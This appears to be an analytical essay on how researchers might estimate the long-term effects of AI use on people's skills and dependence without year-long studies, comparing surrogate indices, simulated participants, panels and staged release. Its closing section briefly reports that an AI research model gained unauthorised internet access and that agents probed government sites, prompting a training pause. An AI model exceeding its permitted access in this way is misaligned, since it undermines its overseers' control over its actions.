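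Evidence that a technology weakens established abilities can accumulate slowly, as it did for satellite navigation. Drivers had been using it for many years when Dahmani and Bohbot published a study of its effects in 2020. Margondai and colleagues report that habitual users had worse spatial memory and that it declined more steeply over three years. The cause is still uncertain, because people whose sense of direction is starting to fail may rely on navigation more. Such fears are not always justified. Margondai and colleagues also cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

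Part of the delay is avoidable, because few researchers have been looking. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling. They suggest this is partly because harms to people's thinking are harder to identify early than, for example, violent or illegal content, which is visible in a model's output.

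## Can the result be known without waiting?

In the 44-week example, exposure and follow-up took 24 weeks however much labour was available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that such limits are weaker than they look. In an online answer titled *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, it concedes that some waiting would remain but says that thinking can often replace waiting. A better scientist learns more from each experiment, finds faster tests, and sometimes realises that existing observations already contain the answer.

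Its main historical example is general relativity. Astronomers did not test Einstein's theory on new data until the solar eclipse of 1919, but careful thinkers could already tell it was right, because it explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

The results of research on doctors are harder to know in advance, because nobody has a theory of skill or belief that makes such exact predictions. Even the ten-month persuasion result was hard to forecast from the one-month result. A far better scientist might find the right theory in the data on human learning collected over the past century. That is hard to rule out, but nobody yet has a method for doing it.

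The institute also points out that people can sometimes prepare for every answer instead of finding out which is true. Engineers programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. Similarly, a hospital could schedule regular days without AI in case AI erodes skill. This makes sense if the precaution has few drawbacks, but patients might lose the benefit of AI on those days, and the hospital would not know whether it had scheduled enough.

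### Predicting the late result from early ones

When the result doctors care about is years away, they often use a surrogate outcome, such as tumour size in place of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. The method uses two groups of people. The first group is in a new experiment, where researchers know who received the treatment and have the early measures, but the late outcome has not happened yet. The second is an earlier group whose early measures and late outcomes are both on record. Researchers do not need to know who in the earlier group received the treatment.

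The calculation has three steps:

1. In the older group, fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and people's background characteristics.
2. Apply the formula to everyone in the new experiment. Each person's predicted outcome is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

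With two early measures and a linear formula, this reduces to

predicted effect = *γ*₁ × (effect on measure 1) + *γ*₂ × (effect on measure 2)

where each *γ* is the change in the late outcome that goes with a one-unit change in that measure in the older group.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, a trial randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside data, fitted the formula to 13,725 people at three other sites, and checked how soon they could have predicted the nine-year result.

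| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

With six quarters (18 months) of data, the index was 6.1 points, nearly the same answer as nine years of data gave. For earnings, the index predicted a gain of $239 a quarter, close to the actual gain of $249. Anyone who assumed that the early effect would last would have overestimated the employment gain by more than 80%. However, a researcher in the 1980s would not have known that six quarters were enough, and stopping after four would have given an estimate about 25% too low.

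The method depends mainly on what Athey and colleagues call surrogacy, the assumption that the early measures carry the whole effect of the treatment on the late outcome. In symbols,

*Y* ⊥ *W* | *S*, *X*

This means that among people with the same early measures *S* and background *X*, knowing whether someone received the treatment *W* gives no further information about the late outcome *Y*.

An invented example shows how the assumption could fail for doctors. Suppose older records show that when doctors spend one minute less inspecting the bowel, their detection rate a year later tends to be 2 points lower. In a three-month trial, AI shortens inspections by one minute, so the index predicts a loss of 2 points. But suppose AI also makes doctors worse at recognising growths, and that this effect takes six months to develop and lowers the detection rate by another 3 points. The true loss is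 then 5 points, and the three-month trial would miss the later 3-point loss even if it included more doctors.

Researchers cannot test surrogacy with the two groups alone, because one lacks the late outcome and the other lacks the treatment. Athey and colleagues could test it in Riverside only because the nine years had already passed. With one quarter of data, surrogacy failed badly. Among people with the same early record, those in the programme later had an employment rate 5.2 points higher. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. When Athey and colleagues dropped the assumption, the same six quarters could not show whether the programme helped, because they were compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

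The second assumption, comparability, is that early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in Riverside as elsewhere. It failed a statistical test. People in Riverside worked about 1 point less than people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimate was still close, perhaps because the shortfall was similar in the programme and control groups and cancelled out when one was subtracted from the other.

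The long-term effects of AI use are also harder to estimate from early results than those of job training. Earlier surrogate methods estimate the long-term effects of short-term treatments, as *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out. But a doctor who has used AI for three months will probably keep using it, and the next nine months of use cannot affect anything measured in the third month.

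### How early measures have performed

Technology companies have tested surrogates more often than AI safety researchers have. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of data from 200 Netflix experiments on personalisation, covering 1,098 variants, to predict the results after 63 days. The paper reports that the predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day results about 95% of the time. About 79% of variants had no significant effect after 63 days, so always guessing "no effect" would have been right 79% of the time, which makes the 95% less impressive. The 95% may also be slightly too high, because the 14-day predictions showed no significant effect for 86.5% of variants and so must have disagreed with the 63-day results for at least 7.5% of them.

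The index detected 65% of the variants that were clearly beneficial after 63 days, and 79% of the variants it selected were beneficial. It never selected a variant that turned out to be clearly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more experiments, which is easy when each takes two weeks instead of nine. Safety researchers could not make up for missed harms by running more experiments, because finding one harm does not undo another that has already reached the public.

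*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day meeting of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The experts largely agreed that a change rarely helps in the short run and harms in the long run, or the reverse. But the size of an effect can change a lot. When the internet radio service Pandora varied how many advertisements listeners heard, some effects more than doubled between two months and a year.

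They also identified some kinds of change for which reversals are more common, including changes to the quality of what people see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some filters against clickbait and similar content | Activity higher after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |
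| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered, then rose, by three months |

In these cases, people seem to have responded sooner to what was appealing than to what was good for them. Dependence on AI may follow the same pattern. The warmer chatbots in the four-week steering trial were most attractive in the first session, before any sign of a problem. Reversals may therefore be more common in research on dependence than in the platforms' experiments as a whole.

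The platforms also have less evidence on harm than on benefit. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually stop an experiment early if it is going badly, so few clearly harmful changes run long enough to show whether the early result predicted the later one.

Cancer medicine has relied on surrogates for longer. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to give a drug accelerated approval based on an early sign such as a shrinking tumour, provided the company later confirms the benefit. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 cancer uses approved this way between 2012 and 2020. By November 2024, trials had found a survival benefit for 27 of them and no survival benefit for 30. The answer for the other 33 was still unknown.

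Some of the 30 may have had a benefit too small for the trials to detect, and a drug can improve a patient's life without extending it. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, only 34 of 102 confirmatory trials found a survival benefit, but 14 of the 35 that reported on quality of life found an improvement.

Patients got these drugs years earlier than they otherwise would have. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* reports a median of 3.1 years between accelerated and full approval across 167 cancer uses. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans about 76,000 extra years of life, and that three uses accounted for 68% of the gain. Early access also cost the public insurer Medicare $20.1 billion. A surrogate that is often wrong can still be worth acting on when some of the drugs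 are very good and the patients have little time.

Accelerated approval also seems to have reduced the pressure to finish the long study. In *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024), 15% of the 46 uses that had been on the market for at least five years still had a confirmatory trial running after a median of 6.3 years. Of the 51 uses in Naci and colleagues' sample that gained full approval, 26 did so based on another surrogate.

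### Why a new kind of AI can break the link

The experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only for experiments similar to the ones it was learned from. An index learned from changes to notifications, for example, could be very misleading about changes to ranking. Simple surrogates are also less reliable for new products and radical changes to old ones.

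Suppose researchers find that people who open a text chatbot more often in their first month are more dependent on it after six months, and they use this to write a formula that predicts dependence. A company then releases an assistant that starts conversations itself. Its prompts lead people to open it more often, even people who would happily give it up, so the formula overestimates dependence. If the next assistant listens all day and nobody has to open it, the formula underestimates dependence.

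An early measure can also stop predicting a later outcome because someone tries to improve the early measure directly. One expert described a case in which engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60. A team could send everyone a notification on day 7, which would raise the first number without raising the second much. AI developers could make the same mistake with good intentions. If they trained a chatbot until its users no longer reported sadness at the end of a conversation, they might remove a warning sign of dependence without reducing the dependence itself.

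Researchers could avoid some of these problems by learning the link from experiments rather than from records of what people chose to do. But Sigerson and colleagues point out that learning it this way takes at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index. An index with four early measures and a six-month outcome would need at least four six-month trials, and trials of chatbot dependence have all been far shorter than six months.

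This problem mainly affects the first few studies. If each new model differs only slightly from the last, a link established in one long trial may hold for several generations, so most later trials could be short. The experts thought even a handful of long experiments would be very valuable for checking a surrogate, but they also concluded that nothing fully replaces a well-run long experiment.

### Simulating the participants

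AI researchers could use a language model to predict how human participants would respond instead of running the study. This works well for short experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the responses of representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones (*r* = 0.85). The later version of the study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges, though it systematically overestimated the size of effects. It also did well on studies that were not public when its training data ended, so its accuracy did not come only from memorized results.

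A framework in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) went beyond surveys and predicted the outcomes of 276 real-world economics experiments with 78% accuracy, though it did worse on complex social issues such as ethnicity and social norms. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) improved a model's predictions by training it on responses from 210 past experiments. Its predictions for unseen studies matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before the training. They suggest using such models to screen hypotheses before testing them on people.

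A language model can predict people's individual answers well and still misestimate an intervention's effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three language models to simulate 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of changing attitudes to climate change. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of each intervention's effect were off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

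Trying to make the simulation more realistic often made this worse. Li and Ji gave the models example answers from similar real people who had received no intervention. The predicted answers became more accurate, but the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For one model, the error in predicting what people would do rose from 8 points to 44. The simulations also overstated how much people act on their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the human participants and 0.39 in one model's simulation.

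The three models were small and are now old, so current ones may do much better. Even so, a researcher can't tell whether the estimated effect is right by checking only whether simulated people sound like real ones.

Predicting how a particular person will change is harder than predicting an average. A simulation of a doctor, for example, would have to lose skill at the speed that fits that doctor's experience and habits. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) concludes that giving a model a richer description of someone does not make it faithful to that individual. Predicting change over months is harder still. Mitchell and colleagues report that most simulators of AI users cover only a few sessions and have difficulty keeping a person's character consistent while letting ordinary events change that person's life.

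In a simulation, a model predicts what would happen to a person who forgot a skill or became attached to a chatbot, but no one does either. This makes the simulation closer to an expert forecast than to an experiment. The forecast may be accurate, but researchers have to compare it with the real result to find out. To check a simulation of a year of AI use, someone must first run the year-long study it was meant to replace.

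The existing tests on individuals also needed data from real people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared simulated people with Americans who had answered up to 16 surveys between April 2020 and January 2021. The simulations could be built quickly because other people had already spent nine months collecting the answers. A simulator that passed such a test for one AI system could save time on the next, but only if the next system affected people in a similar way.

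Simulation may be more useful as a supplement to human data than as a replacement for it. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) write in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* that replacing participants is unreliable. They study methods that combine a model's predictions with answers from real participants, which can make the estimate more precise for the same budget. A long study might then need fewer people, but each of them would still have to take part for the full period.

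### Using months that have already passed

If a million people have already used an AI system for a year, researchers may be able to find its effects in existing records without waiting another year. A large team of AI systems could read millions of hospital reports or conversations in a few days. Companies hold most of the useful conversation data privately, although Mitchell and colleagues note that researchers are building ways for users to donate anonymised chats.

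Usage logs are limited for research on skill because they record what people do with AI, but not what they can still do without it. Mitchell and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2026) for the related risk that removing mental effort with AI may weaken people's agency. A log might show that someone hands a decision to a chatbot every day, but not whether that person could still decide alone. Hospital records are better here because they include procedures done without AI.

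The larger problem is self-selection, since people decide whether and how much to use AI. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured between heavy and light users, and AI could help by extracting details such as a recent divorce from conversations. But researchers cannot tell from the logs alone whether they have adjusted for everything that matters.

Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment assigned listeners at random, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare the true effects with what they would have concluded from ordinary usage data. Sigerson and colleagues report that a wide range of statistical methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong. An AI system could try many more methods, but it would still need the experiment to identify the accurate ones.

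The evidence improves when something other than the user's own choice determines who has AI. Suppose one group of hospitals gets an AI system in January and another in July. Between December and June, detection without AI falls from 28% to 24% in the first group and from 28% to 27% in the second. The estimated effect of AI is

(24 − 28) − (27 − 28) = −3 points

Subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of anything common to all the hospitals, such as the season or a national policy. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison group. The subtraction gives the right estimate only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if the busiest hospitals got the system first. A health service that chose the order by lottery would turn the rollout into a randomised trial at almost no extra cost.

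An outage takes AI away from all its users at once, whether or not they want to stop. This lets researchers briefly observe what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, as with the customer-support agents who temporarily lost their assistant. A team of AI researchers could prepare tests in advance and send them out within minutes of an outage. But outages usually last only hours, so poor performance may reflect surprise or missing files as much as lost skill.

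A ban, or a company's decision to withdraw a model, lasts longer and could show whether people recover. However, many users would switch to another system, and those who didn't might be the ones who had depended on it least. Researchers also cannot choose when such events happen. Existing records are limited to the time people have spent with a system, so a model released three months ago has at most three months of history.

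### Starting before the question is urgent

A standing panel is a group of people who agree to answer questions repeatedly for years, without knowing in advance what the questions will be. The Dutch LISS panel repeatedly surveys members of Dutch households about their health, work, politics and values. It recruits from a random sample of households instead of relying on internet volunteers, as is usual. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses the panel to test simulated people. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out, panels like LISS record how each person changes, whereas a single survey can only compare different people.

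For AI safety, researchers could add short tests of unaided skill, measures of dependence and questions about AI use to a panel. If people became concerned about a particular skill two years later, researchers would already have scores from before and after participants started using AI. They would not have to recruit anyone, and much of the required period of AI use would already have passed.

Panel members would still choose how they use AI, so the panel would need some random assignment to deal with self-selection. Researchers could give a random half free access to an AI system and follow both halves. Some of the control half would use AI anyway, which would make the measured difference smaller, but the comparison would still be fair. AI companies could do something similar by leaving a small random group of consenting users on the old version whenever they change a product. Online platforms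 already do this for some changes. Sigerson and colleagues list four platforms that have run experiments on a single feature for at least three months, and their experts named three more.

Researchers can also follow up with participants from existing trials, as the team behind the political persuasion experiments did months later. If everyone running a trial of AI's effects on people asked participants for permission to contact them again, later researchers could add a follow-up whenever a new question arose.

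Researchers who set up a panel have to guess which skills and beliefs to test, because a test they didn't give in the first year can't provide a baseline in the third. Repeated testing may itself maintain a skill or improve people's scores. Many members will also leave. The 16-wave American study began with 1,797 people, but its core analysis included only the 1,177 who had completed at least eight waves and passed quality checks.

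### How the routes compare

The methods below try to estimate how a year of using an AI system affects people without waiting a year for the result. They are ordered from lowest to highest risk of error, judging by the evidence so far.

| Route | Further wait | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Panel with random access, begun a year ago | Almost none | Dropout, or no early test of the right skill |
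| Records from a staggered rollout | Days or weeks | Early adopters may have been changing differently |
| Surrogate index | Two to three months | Early measures may miss part of the effect |
| Usage logs with no comparison group | Days or weeks | Self-selection can reverse the apparent effect |
| Simulated participants | Days | No demonstrated accuracy for change over months |

The figure for surrogates assumes they save as much time as they did elsewhere. Six quarters out of 36 is equivalent to two months out of a year, and 14 days out of 63 is equivalent to a little under three months. Surrogates would rank higher in the table for a familiar kind of AI whose long-term effects researchers had already measured several times, but for a new kind they may be no safer than logs.

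Simulation saves the most time among the routes that need no earlier exposure, but it is the least reliable for slow change. At present, its best use is probably helping researchers choose which long studies to start. A panel is the most reliable route, but only because its members have already had the long exposure.

If the system came out last week, nobody has used it for a year, so the panel, the rollout records and the usage logs contain almost no evidence about its long-term effects. Researchers then have to rely on surrogates and simulation, which they can check only against long studies of earlier systems.

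## What is a slow study worth when models are replaced every few months?

A long study of an earlier AI system helps with today's decisions only if its results also apply to current systems. Developers replace models so quickly that a model may be out of date before a study of it is published. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September 2026 (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). By 28 September, the company had a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and was delaying its release over safety concerns (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). A 12-week trial that began with GPT-6 Astra on 11 September would have been only in its third week by 28 September.

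The successor might also affect its users differently. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it had become more persistent in completing tasks. An assistant that finishes more of a task itself leaves the user less to practise, so a study of skill loss with the older version might understate the loss with the newer one.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, estimate that developers supersede a model family (a line of related releases, such as GPT-4) every six to nine months. Suppose people use a model for *H* months after its release, and a study that starts on release day takes *T* months. The share of that use that the result can still influence is

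(*H* − *T*)/*H*

or zero if *T* is longer than *H*. With *H* at 7.5 months, a 24-week study would finish in time to influence about a quarter of the model's use, and an 18-month trial of skill loss would be too late to influence any. But if the 18-month result applied to a type of product that people use for ten years, it could still influence 85% of that use. The formula assumes that use is steady and that everyone switches models at once, which is too simple. Even so, a slow study's value clearly depends on how far its result carries over from one model to the next.

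### How old are the models in medical studies?

Evaluation lag is the time from a model's release to the publication of a study that tested it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured it in medicine, using 11,628 papers on language models that appeared in PubMed between January 2023 and June 2026. They could calculate a lag for the 5,775 papers that named a model in the title or abstract. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in spring 2026.

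Some increase was inevitable, because a family with no new releases gets one quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of families as in 2023, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. The actual lag grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, compared with 0.753 in this hypothetical case. Moving to newer models therefore offset

1 − 0.329/0.753 ≈ 56%

of the ageing. Researchers were updating their choice of models, but at little more than half the rate needed to stop the lag from growing.

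Randomised trials were further behind. The index contained only 84, of which 58 named a model family. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old at publication, compared with three months for preprints (papers posted before peer review). After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that trials tested models a median of 4.6 quarters older than other empirical studies did. The size of this gap is uncertain, because it shrank to 1.6 quarters when they compared averages instead of medians, and was then not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

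Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials are out of date mainly because of the models researchers choose, not because trials take longer, and that researchers could change this without making trials any faster. Among studies of model families that were still receiving updates, trials lagged by only 0.02 quarters more than other designs (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 0.55). The difference came from trials of discontinued families, which made up about 62% of all trials. Only 16% of preprints had tested a discontinued family.

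If that were right, the length of human studies would matter much less than the argument for a bottleneck supposes. But the evidence for it is weak. Only 22 trials tested a family that was still receiving updates, and the way Bin Tareaf and colleagues dated the models makes the comparison nearly uninformative about speed. They calculated each paper's lag as

lag = *q* − *r*(*q*)

where *q* is the quarter of publication and *r*(*q*) is the quarter of the family's latest release by then. A trial that used the first version of GPT-4 in 2023 and came out in 2025 would get the date of the latest GPT-4 release, not the date of the version that participants used. Two papers on the same family that came out in the same quarter would have the same lag, even if one took a week and the other took two years. Trials and preprints on families with regular updates would therefore look about equally current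 however long the trials had taken. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose this method to avoid exaggerating the overall lag. It is a reasonable choice for that purpose, but not for comparing the speed of different designs.

The 62% figure has a related problem. A family counts as discontinued if it has had no release since the end of 2023, even if it was current when a study began. A team that began a trial in January 2023 with GPT-3.5, then the newest model in ChatGPT, and published two years later would appear to have chosen a discontinued family. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also group papers that name ChatGPT with papers that name GPT-3.5, so an abstract that mentions only "ChatGPT" may count as a study of GPT-3.5 even if the participants used a later model.

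The time trials take could explain the whole lag. Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that randomised trials take one to two years, or four to eight quarters, from design to publication. The median trial's lag of seven quarters is within that range, as it would be if every team had chosen the newest model when designing its trial. Some teams surely chose old models, perhaps because they were cheaper or more familiar. To find out how many, researchers would need to compare each model's release date with the date the trial began. An AI system could probably collect those dates for all 58 trials in an afternoon.

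Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that 22 trials cannot rule out an effect of trial length. They also did not separate trials by how long participants used the AI system, and many of the trials may have involved only a single session. A team running a one-session trial can avoid most of the lag by choosing a new model and publishing quickly. In an 18-month trial of skill loss, even a model that was new on the first day will be six quarters old by the end, and any time spent on analysis will add to the lag.

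### Studies that outlast their models

Researchers can make a finding last by studying a trait that many models share instead of a particular product. Kirk and colleagues did this when they set one model to five levels of warmth. Measuring the trait's effect on people takes weeks or months, but researchers can measure the trait in a new model from its replies alone.

As an invented example, suppose a six-month trial finds that users' dependence scores rise by 2 points for every unit of warmth. A company then releases a new chatbot. AI systems rate several thousand of its replies in an afternoon and find that it is 1.5 units warmer than the old one. The predicted increase in dependence is

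2 × 1.5 = 3 points

Researchers would wait six months once, and could then make a prediction for each new model in a day. This is a good use of AI labour, since more labour can speed up the rating of replies.

The prediction is reliable only if the new model's warmth is within the range the trial tested and nothing else that affects dependence has changed. Dependence might rise much faster at warmth levels above that range. If the new chatbot also remembers earlier conversations and the old one did not, the prediction of 3 points could be far too low.

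Memory is itself a trait that researchers could test. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) suggest comparisons that vary one memory practice or one way of responding while keeping other features similar. They hypothesize that four features might strengthen an assistant's influence over repeated use: it writes a new reply for each user, infers things from what the user says, may remember those inferences across sessions, and can advise the same person on work, shopping and relationships. Assistants from many companies have these features, so a trial of any one feature would probably stay relevant for longer than a trial of GPT-6 Astra.

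Researchers can also treat the model as a replaceable part of the trial, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend. The treatment group would get the best available assistant, replaced whenever a better one came out, and the control group would get no assistant. The comparison would still be fair, and it would measure the effect of a year with up-to-date AI, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy AI for its doctors. But researchers could not tell which model had caused the effect.

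This conflicts with the advice in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* to keep the model version fixed. A compromise would be to randomise the update as well. If a new model came out in month four, a random half of the treatment group would switch to it and the rest would keep the old one. Any later difference between the halves would come from the update, since both had the same history.

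Randomising the update requires far more people, because the difference between two models is probably smaller than the difference between having AI and having none. If it is half as large, each half of the treatment group must be four times the size of the original group, so the treatment group needs eight times as many people. The company would also have to keep the old model running until the trial ends, though a team using a model that anyone can download could run its own copy instead.

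Recording the model version is much easier. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the 58 trials identified the version in their titles or abstracts, compared with 83% of papers that compared models. Some of the other trials may have given it in the main text. If researchers do not record the version anywhere, nobody can later work out which traits the participants were exposed to. Keeping the conversations, with the participants' consent, would be even better, because researchers could measure a trait that nobody had thought of when the trial began, even after the company had withdrawn the model.

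### When a finding carries over

A finding is more likely to carry over to new models if they share the feature of the old ones that caused it. For example, doctors might get worse at spotting growths because software marks the growths for them. More accurate software would still mark the growths, and the doctors' skills might decline further if they trusted it more. How fast people forget an unused skill should also stay about the same whichever system took over the work.

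Findings that depend on a model's mistakes are less stable. Suppose a system gives wrong advice in 10% of cases and doctors accept 40% of that wrong advice, which leads to 4 errors in every 100 cases. If the next system is wrong in 2% of cases and doctors accept the same share, they make 0.8 errors per 100. But doctors who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully. If they accept 80% of the wrong advice, they make 1.6 errors, twice as many as you would predict from the old study. Researchers can measure the new system's error rate in a day, but they need a new human study to find out how often doctors accept its wrong advice.

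A finding may not carry over at all if the new system changes what people do. A doctor who works with an AI assistant still reads each scan, while a doctor who supervises an AI agent may only approve its reports. A study of assistants would probably be a poor guide to how fast doctors lose skill when they supervise agents. Careful trials of agents are also scarce. Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted 678 medical papers on AI agents, the fastest-growing topic in their index, and only seven used a randomised, controlled or prospective design.

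Users change as well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that results from people who know AI well may not apply to people with less experience. The reverse is also plausible, so a 2024 study of people new to chatbots may not apply to the same people two years later. The guidelines recommend treating a single study as evidence about one configuration. A report of the result should name the population, task, kind of AI access, comparison group and study length, and say that applying the result more widely requires more evidence.

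Requiring a full new study for every model would make almost all long-term evidence useless, so researchers need a quicker check, such as repeating the first two weeks of the old study with the new model. If the early results differed, researchers would have good reason to doubt the old long-term finding. A match would make that finding more credible, although the new model might still have an effect that takes months to appear.

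### Decisions before the results arrive

Companies and regulators will often have to decide about a model before anyone has studied it for long. A company can release the model in stages, starting with a small group and watching for problems before everyone else gets it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety measures for three stages: research in a contained environment, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. During staff use, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour. These are checks on the model rather than on its effects on staff, and employees of an AI company would also be an unusual sample for studying dependence.

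Staged release would provide better evidence about how models affect people if companies chose the first users at random. Suppose a company offers a new companion chatbot to a random 1% of 100 million consenting users and makes the others wait six months as a control group. If one user in 200 becomes dependent in that time, about 5,000 people are affected before the company finds out, compared with about 500,000 if it had released the chatbot to everyone at once.

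A six-month delay for every model would not slow improvement, because new models would arrive as often as before. Most users would lose half a year of each model's benefits, and the company might lose customers, since a competitor that did not wait would always seem to be ahead. A company acting alone might therefore give up the policy, but a rule for the whole industry would remove that pressure.

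Under conditional approval, a regulator lets a company sell a product before the long-term results are in, provided the company completes a study by a deadline. Accelerated approval of cancer drugs works this way, and some of the required trials were still running after more than six years. AI adds a difficulty because if the deadline is 18 months after release and companies replace their models every six to nine months, no model will still be on the market when its study is due. A company could avoid reporting any results by replacing each model before its deadline. To prevent this, the condition would have to apply to the product, such as a company's companion chatbot, even when the model changes.

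Monitoring after release can begin immediately, and AI labour makes it cheap. Li and colleagues suggest watching for patterns that build up over many conversations, such as an assistant repeatedly endorsing a user's view without good reason, giving ever narrower recommendations, or continually returning to a weakness it has inferred in the user. They say researchers still need to validate these signals. They also warn that detecting such patterns can require sensitive personal histories, and recommend collecting as little data as possible and keeping it for a limited time.

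Li and colleagues also propose that providers state what their safety evidence covers, including which people and configurations they tested and how long they followed the participants. A company could publish this on the day of release, without waiting for a new study. For a companion chatbot, the company might report that the longest trial lasted four weeks and that nobody has tested the effect of a year's use. This would make it harder to present a month without harm as proof of long-term safety, though the long-term evidence would still be missing.

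The main objection, which Li and colleagues raise themselves, is that long-term research is expensive and may delay useful products. They answer that the amount of evidence needed should depend on the product's purpose and how it might plausibly cause harm. A tool for one isolated task would need much less evidence than a chatbot that acts as a permanent personal adviser. In the meantime, companies could test easily reversible safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what an assistant remembers about them. Li and colleagues do not ask companies to rule out every long-term harm before release.

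This answer works well for products with a narrow purpose, such as software that marks growths during a colonoscopy. It is harder to apply to general assistants, because the same assistant may correct someone's spreadsheet and advise them about their marriage. If a regulator judged each assistant by its most demanding use, all of them would need long-term evidence. A company allowed to choose the description might call its assistant a productivity tool. The regulator could instead look at how people actually use the assistant, but that is known only after release.

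### How study lengths compare with recent pauses

Some companies have recently chosen to slow down. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Neither company slowed down to give researchers time for human studies. The table compares the two pauses with the studies and estimates in earlier sections.

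| Pause or study | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | 11 days |
| Longest randomised exposure in trials of chatbot dependence | About 5 weeks |
| Anthropic's delay | At least 6 weeks |
| Median time to form a habit | About 9 weeks |
| Exposure and follow-up in the 44-week example | 24 weeks |
| Longest follow-up of AI persuasion | Up to 10 months |
| Shortest decisive trial of skill loss | 18 months |

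Anthropic's six-week delay would have been long enough for a trial like the four-week study of warm and cold chatbots, if the researchers had ethics approval and participants ready on the first day. The trial of skill loss would take 13 times as long as the delay.

People can still use released models while training is paused, so studies of those models can continue, and the pause may keep the models current for longer. If Anthropic's next model came out six weeks later than planned, a model that would have been replaced after six to nine months would stay current 15% to 23% longer. The delay may be shorter, though. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages of training anyway.

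Competition limits how long one company can wait. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that gave up a three-month lead could wait for a 12-week exposure, but not for a 12-week follow-up as well.

When OpenAI announced its September training pause, it did not set an end date. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). A company could similarly make the wider release of a companion chatbot depend on a six-month trial, and continue training other models while it waited.

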